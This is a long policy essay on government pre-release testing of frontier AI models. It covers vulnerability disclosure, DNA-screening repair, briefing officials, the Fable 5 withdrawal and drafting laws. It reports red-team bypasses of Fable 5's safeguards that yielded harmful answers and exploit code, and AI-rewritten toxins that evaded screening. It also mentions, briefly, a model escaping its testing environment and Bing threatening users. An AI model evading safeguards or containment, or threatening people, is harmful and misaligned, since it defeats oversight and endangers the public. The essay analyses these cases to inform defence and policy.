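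AI probably raises the chance that someone else will find the same flaw. Anthropic justified its shorter disclosure deadlines by arguing that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Its ledger offers some support for this. According to VulnCheck, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between early September and early November. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so much of the rise may reflect the timing of updates. But if other people are finding the same flaws, a stockpile loses value sooner and keeping one becomes more dangerous for the public.

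The agency that holds the flaw may disagree, because it gets the whole intelligence benefit while banks and hospitals bear most of the risk. This matters for pre-release testing because the NSA's director decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers, and the NSA is responsible for both spying and cyber defence. Companies might also hesitate to hand over a model if they suspect officials will use it to attack their customers' software.

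One answer is to give the access to a defensive agency that has no hacking operations of its own, such as CISA or CAISI. In April 2026, however, the NSA was using Mythos Preview while CISA had received only a briefing. CISA would need more staff to do the job well, and a rule to stop it from quietly passing flaws to agencies that want to keep them secret. Britain has partly separated these roles. AISI belongs to the science department, but the NCSC, its natural partner for warnings, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

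A law could also require any agency that uses a pre-release model to find a software flaw to tell the software's maker within, say, 30 days. Or it could let officials evaluate the model but forbid them to search real software with it. That would stop them from hoarding new flaws they found with the model, but they also could not use it to find flaws to report to Mozilla or a water company's suppliers.

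## Preparing biosecurity defences

New vaccines and better systems for spotting outbreaks take months or years to develop, so a few weeks' notice is less likely to help against biological weapons than against hacking.

Suppose testers find, 20 days before a launch, that a new model can guide people with little training through making a known pathogen. Officials could alert laboratories and health agencies, and ask companies that make synthetic DNA to update their order-screening software. They could also widen disease surveillance or pay for vaccine research. The table compares the time these defences need with the 20 days left in a 30-day window after ten days of testing.

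| Defence | Time needed | What officials could do in 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Alert laboratories, DNA suppliers and health agencies | Probably days | Finish |
| Update DNA screening software against a new kind of design | About nine months in one documented case | Start sooner, and perhaps finish a narrow fix |
| Bring DNA screening up to a stricter national standard | About two years under US guidance | Start sooner |
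| Widen disease surveillance | Probably a year or more | Start sooner |
| Develop a vaccine | 100 days from identifying the threat, as a target | Very little without a known pathogen |

The times for alerts and surveillance are rough judgements. British ministers wrote to businesses eight days after the launch of Mythos Preview, and a letter to laboratories shouldn't take longer. Wider surveillance means hiring staff, buying equipment and persuading hospitals to send in samples. Governments already had plenty of reasons to do this. *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, 2026) reports that outbreaks in 2025, including mpox, Ebola and measles, showed persistent weaknesses in early detection.

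The vaccine figure comes from the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) tracks its progress. According to Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical Risk Is Undermining Global Pandemic Preparedness*, the target is out of reach in many areas because investment is falling and a few funders pay for much of the work.

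The 100 days also start only when somebody identifies a pandemic threat. Officials who learn that a model could help people make pathogens still don't know which pathogen an attacker would choose, so vaccine developers have nothing specific to work on. If the tests pointed to one pathogen, developers could begin at once. But a vaccine doesn't help until it is finished, so starting 20 days earlier would matter only if the capability took between 80 and 100 days to spread.

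### Repairing DNA screening

Scientists can order genes from companies that make DNA to specification. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with known toxins and pathogens. This screening is valuable because a biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, and the screening works the same way whichever AI model produced the design.

In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found a weakness in the screening software. Openly available AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite a toxin into a version that might still work but that the software no longer recognised. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on Horvitz's website, dates their first internal report to 27 October 2023. They had tried thousands of versions of the toxin ricin on the screening systems of two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and virtually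 all got through.

Horvitz and Wittmann kept the finding confidential while they looked for a fix. They told the suppliers' leaders and a few trusted contacts in government, including biosecurity staff at the White House science office, as Horvitz recounts in Microsoft Research's *Ideas* (2025). The biosecurity lead at the National Security Council told them they probably shouldn't distribute the paper, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). They also brought in the makers of the screening software, who had to know about the problem to fix it.

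The group showed early on that it could make the software catch the rewritten ricin, but a fix for ricin might have missed every other toxin. The researchers therefore tested about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins (Science News, *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*). Around July 2024, about nine months after the first report, they told DNA suppliers worldwide about the weakness and the fix at the same time.

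Before the repair, detection varied greatly between programs. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one program flagged only about 23% of the variants. After the repair, the programs flagged 72% of all variants on average. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) reports that they caught 97% of the variants that seemed more likely to work. The 97% figure matters more, because failing to flag a harmless protein does no damage. But the researchers used computer predictions to decide which variants were likely to work, without making any of them.

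Publication took longer than the repair. The team released a preprint in December 2024, and *Science* published the final paper in October 2025. The team spent weeks consulting government agencies and biosecurity experts about how much to reveal. *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague for others to reproduce, The Tech reports. A non-profit now decides who may see the sensitive data.

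This is good evidence that a confidential warning can help defenders, because suppliers had a fix before most potential attackers knew of the weakness. It is poor evidence for pre-release access, because Microsoft's scientists made the discovery with tools that anyone could download, and officials mainly advised on secrecy.

If government testers had made the same discovery 20 days before a model's launch, they could have gathered the right people and perhaps fixed the software for one toxin. The suppliers would have needed about eight more months, during which customers would have had the model.

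That delay may be less dangerous than it would be in computer security, where attackers constantly try to break in. An executive at Twist says in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) that the company has referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. He thinks the number of people trying to misuse the technology may be close to zero. But the referrals don't include orders that the screening missed, and a single successful attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks.

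Some suppliers also don't screen their orders, so updated software doesn't help there. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. The institute is one of two main organisers of a letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, described in GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. Congress could do that without seeing another unreleased model, and later software repairs would then reach more suppliers.

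### Why biological tests give a less certain warning

Testers knew GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into AISI's hardest range when it produced the right password hash. Biological testers can't let a model help somebody make a weapon and then see whether it works. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told Michigan Public that even making the redesigned toxins to check them might breach international treaties. Testers therefore have to rely on written questions, plans that experts mark, or laboratory work with harmless substitutes.

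Models do very well on written questions, often better than experts. But someone still has to do the laboratory work, and a person with good instructions can fail at it, for example by killing every cell in the dish.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much the models help in practice. They randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

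The core sequence consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, so it doesn't show that the models were useless.

Other results from the trial favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though chance could explain the difference. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated from the pooled results that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single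 model.

In a companion survey, specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted a much clearer result, expecting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Officials who relied on either the models' exam scores or these forecasts would have overestimated how much the models helped beginners.

They would also be wrong to take the trial as reassurance about today's models. It tested mid-2025 models on people who had received four hours of training in how to use them, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate. The trial could have fitted into only the longest of the access windows that officials have discussed for cyber models. The laboratory work ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the results came out almost six months later. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the participants had finished.

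A more conclusive trial would need more people. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI and a new model doubles that rate, researchers would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than three times as many as Hong's team had. This assumes a one-sided test, like the one in this trial, at the usual 5% significance level.

### When a developer reports one threshold but not the next

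Developers can't wait for a trial like that before each launch, so they rely on judgement. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain a known weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons.

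Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not the more serious CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 too, with the same protections. Whether a model has reached CB-2 can be hard to judge. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, *Claude Fable 5*, calls the decision that the model fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

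Officials should treat the first credible report that a model has crossed CB-1 as a reason to finish the quick defensive work against known weapons. They can check that DNA suppliers have updated their software, find out which suppliers don't screen, and review stocks of existing vaccines and treatments. Later reports of the same kind add little. Anthropic had already concluded that Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1 in the spring of 2026, so a government that had done nothing by July was already late and didn't need early access to Opus 5 to know that.

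Waiting for CB-2 before starting the slow work would be a mistake. Suppose a surveillance network takes 18 months to build, a developer releases the first CB-2 model in 12 months, and the capability becomes widely available seven months later. Officials who start now would finish one month before the capability is widely available, but if they wait for the CB-2 announcement, they would finish 11 months after. A 30-day access window would reduce that delay by only 20 days.

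The case against starting now is that CB-2 may be years away, or that the money might do more good elsewhere. Surveillance and better DNA screening are easier to justify than most precautions, because surveillance also detects natural outbreaks and screening can stop dangerous orders that involve no AI. Justifying a stockpile against one speculative weapon would take much stronger evidence.

A company's threshold is also a poor trigger for public spending because the company can change it. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in version 3.3 of its policy, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The threshold previously covered helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Now a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet, and a government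 that had tied its plans to CB-2 might now act later. Officials could instead set their own intermediate trigger, such as a developer's admission that it can no longer clearly rule out CB-2.

Government specialists could help with those unclear cases, especially if they know things about weapons programmes that companies don't. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of a later model, notes how much Anthropic's finding depended on labour-intensive evaluations. A second opinion from the government would probably be slow for the same reason. But for a programme that takes 18 months, an opinion a month after launch is nearly as useful as one before it.

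### Repeated access over several years

Twenty days is about 7% of the time it took to repair DNA screening and less than 3% of two years. Officials planning defences that take months or years to build need to know how quickly models are approaching a dangerous level, and they can learn that only by testing successive models in the same way.

Suppose a government ran a trial like Hong's every year, with the same tasks and enough participants. If the AI group's success rate rose from 5% to 10% and then 20%, the government would have a strong reason to pay for surveillance and vaccine research, even if each result came out months after the models went on sale. The testers would need continuing access to versions without safeguards, but they wouldn't need to see each model before its release.

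The team that repaired DNA screening has already shown the benefit of retesting it. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four of the repaired programs a harder test. Two performed well without changes, and the other two did better in upgraded or alternative versions. The researchers concluded that the repairs work against today's widely used design tools but would fail against tools that could produce working proteins with very little resemblance to natural ones. They want the current screening methods replaced before such tools exist, but no replacement is ready to use.

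Governments have time to prepare, though nobody knows how much. US guidance from 2024 set October 2026 as the target for a stricter screening standard, a lead time of about two years, so a government that wants the next standard in place by 2029 should probably begin writing it in 2027. Annual tests of biological design tools could show whether it needs to hurry. Many of those tools come from outside the big AI companies and are free to download, so a testing mandate limited to frontier models would not cover them.

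A single twenty-day window could still be useful if testers found a danger that could be fixed quickly, such as a narrow group of DNA orders that screening software misses. That might be enough time to fix the problem, provided officials already knew whom to call at each supplier and had permission to tell them about it.

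## Briefing ministers and national security agencies

The argument's fourth premise is that officials take the useful actions available to them. Intelligence agencies have good reason to doubt this, because they have often warned leaders who then did too little.

### Strategic and tactical warning

Intelligence specialists distinguish between strategic warning that a danger is growing and tactical warning that a particular attack is coming soon. The United States had both before the attack on Pearl Harbor. On 27 November 1941, the US Navy sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" that listed likely Japanese targets in South-East Asia. On 7 December, radar operators in Hawaii detected the attacking planes less than an hour before the first bombs fell.

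Neither warning helped much. The army's commander in Hawaii, who had received a similar message, was worried about sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them. This made them easy to bomb. The officer who took the radar operators' call assumed the planes were American.

A government can be warned of a threat and still fail to respond sensibly. In a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the worst intelligence failures are more often the fault of the leaders who receive intelligence than of the people who collect or analyse it. Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst who wrote the handbook *Anticipating Surprise*, thought a warning was useless unless leaders received it and realised that they had been warned.

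A model test mostly supplies strategic warning. When AISI found that Mythos Preview could complete AISI's 32-step network attack, ministers learned that attacks on weakly defended companies would become easier, but not who would attack which companies, or when. Officials with early access know the release date, but that tells them only when the danger may start to spread. A test comes closer to tactical warning when it finds a specific flaw in a product, because the product's maker then knows what to fix.

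Ministers can easily agree with a strategic warning and put off acting on it. On 30 March 2026, Britain's NCSC reported that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Ministers didn't write to businesses until after the launch of Mythos Preview, which seems to have influenced them more than the trend did.

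Repeated warnings make this worse. Developers release a record-breaking model every month or two, and a minister who keeps hearing that the latest one is the most dangerous yet will struggle to tell which warning requires a new response. Testers could help by reporting both the score and what has changed for defenders, such as "attackers no longer need an expert for this step".

### How a finding reaches a decision-maker

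An American finding can travel by at least two routes, one of which runs from CAISI through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce to experts on weapons or secret networks in other agencies. Someone still has to brief the officials who can spend money or give orders.

The other route begins at the NSA, which runs the classified benchmarking under Executive Order 14409. Its director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to combining these roles because nobody outside the agency has both the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake. The benchmarking results are initially secret within the NSA, which then has to share them with its partners in the scheme, the Treasury and Homeland Security.

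When several offices are involved, each may receive only part of the information. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company dealt with the national cyber director, the White House science office, the Treasury, Commerce and the national security agencies as the administration developed its approach. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the response to Mythos, largely because of the threat to the financial system. If the threat had been mainly to hospitals or water plants, such a powerful official might not have taken up the issue.

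The British route looks shorter. AISI's staff and the technology secretary work in the same department, and the NCSC can turn technical findings into advice for businesses. That may be why ministers could cite AISI's results in their April letter so soon after the Mythos launch.

Dangers that develop more slowly can be harder to bring to ministers' attention. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment ranks threats by likelihood and impact. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. If AISI's tests suggested that models might help people design new pathogens in three years' time, the ministers who would have to pay for disease surveillance now might not find that danger in the assessment meant to guide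 them.

### What secrecy costs

The White House finished its framework for testing frontier models by the deadline of 1 August 2026 but did not publish it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. A White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that a meeting with industry would follow, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Three of the companies whose models the government would test therefore knew more about the process than most of the people who would have to respond to the results.

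There are good reasons to classify some of this. A test may draw on what an agency knows about foreign hackers or unpublished software flaws. If the test questions leaked, developers could train their models on them, and the scores would mean less. Companies will also share more if they trust officials to protect their trade secrets. The administration says it prefers a voluntary scheme because it doesn't want to burden innovation, but that doesn't justify hiding how the scheme works.

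An administration official came closer to giving a reason for controlling the order in which people find out. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the official said that models at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration so that it could make sure the government's national security apparatus was sufficiently hardened. That is a sensible use of early access, but it puts the government's own networks first, and the operators of power grids and water plants also need time to prepare.

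Classified findings can go only to people with a clearance and an official need to know. That excludes most engineers at infrastructure companies, many state officials and most legislators, as well as allied governments unless Washington chooses to share. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the American threshold, which no outsider can see, with the European Union's approach. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but its powers are set out in published law.

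Intelligence agencies can share part of a secret report with people who have a lower clearance or none by adding a tearline, a version that omits the sources and methods. A tearline for a model test might give water companies an instruction without identifying the model or describing the attack.

Critics of the framework mostly accept the need for some secrecy. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, concedes that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that specific technical findings can stay classified. She wants the government to publish:

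- the kinds of capability that bring a model under review
- the longest a review can last, with release as the default when time runs out
- the criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations that get early access
- a way for developers to see the reasons for a decision and appeal against it
- yearly figures on reviews and prompt notice of any restriction.

She cites as precedent the export rules for encryption, under which the government published the key lengths that triggered controls but kept its assessment methods secret. The Federation of American Scientists also proposes that research centres already doing classified work for the Defense Department check the NSA's assessments, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation admits that the outside check would take extra time, which matters when the window is 30 days.

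These demands would make the process fairer and easier to judge. Most concern how officials treat developers, so they would do little to get a warning to a water company. For that, the government also needs a rule about whom the testers must tell, in how much detail and by when.

De Mooy writes that days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its assessments. The ban can't have been complete, because on 23 July CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. This was a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model and four days before the company's deadline for letting anyone download the weights. Network defenders could read the results, and the testers didn't need a secret framework to get them.

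### The order against Fable 5

The hardest case for the fourth premise is the Commerce Department's action in June 2026 against Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Officials had seen the model before launch and, according to a source close to Anthropic, raised no objection. They then forced it off the market three days later. The table combines accounts from Herrera and Nolan, Axios, Anthropic and SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

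| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Weeks before launch | US officials and AISI help test Fable's safeguards |
| Before 9 June | Anthropic tells the government the launch date several times; the NSA presses for emergency export controls |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models; the head of AISI's red team reports partly bypassing Fable's safeguards |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calls Bessent about a bypass that Amazon's researchers have found |
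| 12 June, 1pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down |
| 12 June, 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the export-control order; both models are offline by about 10pm |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The controls were in force for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, but customers could not use Fable again until the 19th day, so accounts differ on whether the suspension lasted 18 or 19 days.

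Officials may not have known about Amazon's particular technique before launch, but they had good reason to expect something like it. Anthropic said at launch that no model's safeguards were likely to resist every attack. AISI's testers had got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours of getting access, and after two more days they could sometimes make the model carry out several harmful steps in a row. AISI's red-team lead described this work on launch day, so his team must have done much of it earlier. It is unclear whether AISI had told the Americans.

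There is better evidence that somebody ignored a warning. The NSA was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable launched, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Yet Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the government explicitly approved the launch. Both accounts could be true if the NSA lost the argument, or if the officials who dealt with Anthropic never heard it. Either way, the order followed only after Jassy's warning, which was almost accidental. He mentioned the bypass during a scheduled talk with the White House about something else, and officials suggested that he call Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted the administration.

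Officials may also have misread the finding. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code. One of them, Kimi K2.7, came from a Chinese developer beyond the order's reach. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

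Officials insisted that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities and accused Anthropic of taking the problem too lightly. The order gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, so outsiders can't easily weigh the officials' evidence against Anthropic's. Most of the evidence that officials misread the bypass comes from Anthropic, the company that lost its product. But government testers could have repeated Anthropic's simple test before anyone imposed a deadline, by giving other models the same tasks and checking whether Fable did anything more.

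CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the original safeguards and the stronger set that Anthropic built during the suspension. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the centre thought well of the original safeguards, even though their weakness had prompted the order.

Another explanation is that the order had more to do with trust than with any test. The administration had approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it cut the company off quickly when asked, but officials had already threatened export controls. When they lifted the controls, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests,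 according to Bove (2026). That could refer to safeguards, loyalty or both. If distrust drove the decision, better testing would not have prevented it.

Misreading and distrust probably both played a part, since officials who distrust a company are less likely to believe it when it calls a flaw minor. The government had the model, helped to test it and knew when it would be released, so lack of access was not the main problem. But it had not decided how serious a bypass would have to be to justify withdrawing a product.

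The order also shows that a fast response can do harm. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in his country had lost access overnight, SiliconANGLE reports. Organisations using Mythos 5 to repair their own software also lost access to it, some for two weeks and others for longer. If a warning leads officials to act in a way that does more harm than good, B in the formula for the value of a test is negative, and a greater chance that they act lowers the test's value.

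### Deciding in advance what a finding will trigger

Governments can respond faster and better to a test result if they choose their response before the test. Mengesha and colleagues borrow the idea of an if-then commitment from AI developers, some of whom have promised to take stated precautions if a model reaches a stated level of danger. A government can make the same kind of commitment. The test result then triggers the response, so officials don't have to predict when a model will reach that level. They do need to know beforehand who will act, and with what authority, money and expertise.

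The plan below is an invented example for an American access-only mandate.

| Finding | Who acts first | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds a serious flaw in a widely used product | CISA | Tell the maker the same day; warn users to expect an urgent patch |
| The model completes a type of attack that no earlier model could | CISA | Send operators a pre-written alert within two days |
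| Testers find a narrow bypass that gives no more help than other models do | The developer | Fix it by an agreed date; officials take no further action |
| Testers find a broad bypass that unlocks abilities no other public model has | A named cabinet member | Ask the developer to pause; consider legal powers that lawyers have already reviewed |

If a plan like this had existed in June, officials would have had to compare Fable with other models to decide whether Amazon's report belonged in the third or fourth row. The last response still depends on the developer's cooperation or on other laws.

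Planning how to act on test findings can be worth more than better testing. In the earlier hypothetical example, the test lost $5m if officials acted on only 5% of new findings but was worth $40m if they acted on half. A plan that raised the share from 5% to half would add $45m per model, minus the cost of preparing it.

However, officials should automate only responses that do little harm when an alarm is false. Suppose 10 out of 200 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. It will flag 9 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms will be false. That is tolerable if an alarm only sends an email telling operators to check their updates, but not if every alarm takes a product away from millions of people. More disruptive responses need a second test and a named person to make the decision.

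Agreeing on the triggers is difficult. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action. After the Fable order, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating bypasses. Anthropic proposes scoring each bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On the company's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure. It might have scored higher on ease, since Anthropic called it relatively simple. Developers have a motive to give bypasses of their own models low scores, so a government that used the scale would want CAISI or another independent body to assign the scores.

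A detailed plan can also prepare a country for the wrong emergency. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms could spread a virus, as happened with COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend planning around the capabilities a government needs in many different crises. For each type of threat, they combine three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, to produce eight scenarios. They then ask whether each government capability would help, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

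In the team's small pilot, officials could seldom have used a capability in time unless they had prepared it beforehand. Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. The team treats the ranking as tentative because it rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities it listed, each at most twice. But these two would be useful after almost any alarming test, so a government could start preparing them without agreeing on which danger is most likely.

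A plan with classified triggers needs an unclassified part that the people who must act on it can practise. Without practice, an engineer at a water company may spend the first day after a real alert finding out whether it is genuine and whether she has permission to shut down the pumps.

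## Using test findings to draft legislation

Supporters of pre-release testing also hope that it will let legislators base rules on evidence instead of guesswork. Whittlestone and Clark had this in mind when they warned of uninformed lawmaking in 2021. But officials might gain only 20 days from a 30-day window, which is very little compared with the time Congress takes to legislate.

On 4 June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte, the Democrat Lori Trahan and four other House members published a 269-page draft law on AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced a bill that grew out of it, the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was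 still rewriting it in November and was considering going ahead without Obernolte. By 4 December there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The process had already taken six months, so twenty days' notice of one model would have made little difference to it.

Getting test findings early could matter more just before a vote. Congress usually passes a large defence bill near the end of the year, and in late 2026 members were trying to attach limits on chip exports to it. A test result that might have changed a clause could have to wait a year if it arrived a week after the vote. Presidents can act faster than Congress. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though some of that time went on arguments over the order's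 terms, which earlier testing would not have settled.

### The evidence dilemma

Legislators face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no particular policy and leaves legislators to decide which mistake would be worse.

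The trial by Hong and colleagues shows why the choice is hard. Its inconclusive results might have made strict rules look premature, but they came from tests of models that developers had already replaced.

Legislators can learn sooner from pre-release tests what a model can do, but the tests can't show how many people will try to misuse it or whether a proposed rule would stop them. That evidence comes mostly after release, from real incidents and from places that have tried the rule. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, so a reassuring result is a weak reason to leave the law unchanged.

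### How much evidence a law needs

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of frontier models, and argued that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before adopting "highly committal policy".

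There are good reasons to require strong evidence before regulating AI. A rule based on a wrong guess costs money, can be hard to repeal, and may distract officials from more serious dangers. But Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard makes the missing evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A dangerous technology can also look safe until its first disaster, as the space shuttle Challenger did through nine successful launches. And the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. That history is a reason to ask who benefits from waiting, though it doesn't show that AI companies are wrong about the risks.

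Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a system (such as a ban on certain uses), and process rules, which govern how they do it (such as a duty to register a model or report on its risks). They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban. But it is also a reason to introduce a reporting duty sooner, because the duty produces the information that legislators lack. They list 15 measures that would produce such information, including model registration, independent risk assessments and government institutes that evaluate AI systems.

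An access-only mandate is also a process rule, since it produces information and leaves the release decision to the developer. But their argument is weaker for this kind of mandate than for a register. They call the downside of registration negligible because the worst likely outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. A developer that hands over an unreleased model also risks theft and delay.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. They also criticise Bommasani's group for not disclosing that five of its members had ties to industry, which is a reason to read its article carefully but doesn't make it wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts a broad range of evidence because the science of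 evaluating AI is immature, and recommends several policies that would generate more of it.

Much of the remaining dispute is about how much evidence would justify bans, licences and other heavy restrictions. People who want proof of marginal risk have a reason to support government testing, since comparing a new model with older ones directly measures part of that risk. They may still fear that the results will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only because the information persuaded policymakers, which evidence-based policy is supposed to allow.

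### From Mythos Preview to the bills of 2026

The events of 2026 give some idea of whether American lawmakers use government tests. The table shows the evidence that they and the president publicly cited after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Evidence cited | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Letter from 35 House members | Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws | Anthropic |
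| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | No model or test named | Not applicable |
| 26 June | Letter from Senator Ted Budd | Tests of Chinese DeepSeek models | CAISI |
| 23 July | Statements by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors | A model escaped from its developer's testing environment | The developer, through an accident |
| 23 July | Announcement of the AI Kill Switch Act | The break-in at Hugging Face and the order against Fable 5 | OpenAI, through an accident, and the Commerce Department |

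In a letter to the national cyber director, House members led by Bob Latta relied on Anthropic's account of what Mythos Preview could do (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). They didn't cite the test results AISI had published the month before. ThaiCERT's *U.S. Congress Accelerates Review of “Mythos” AI Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic also demonstrated the model to the House homeland security committee behind closed doors.

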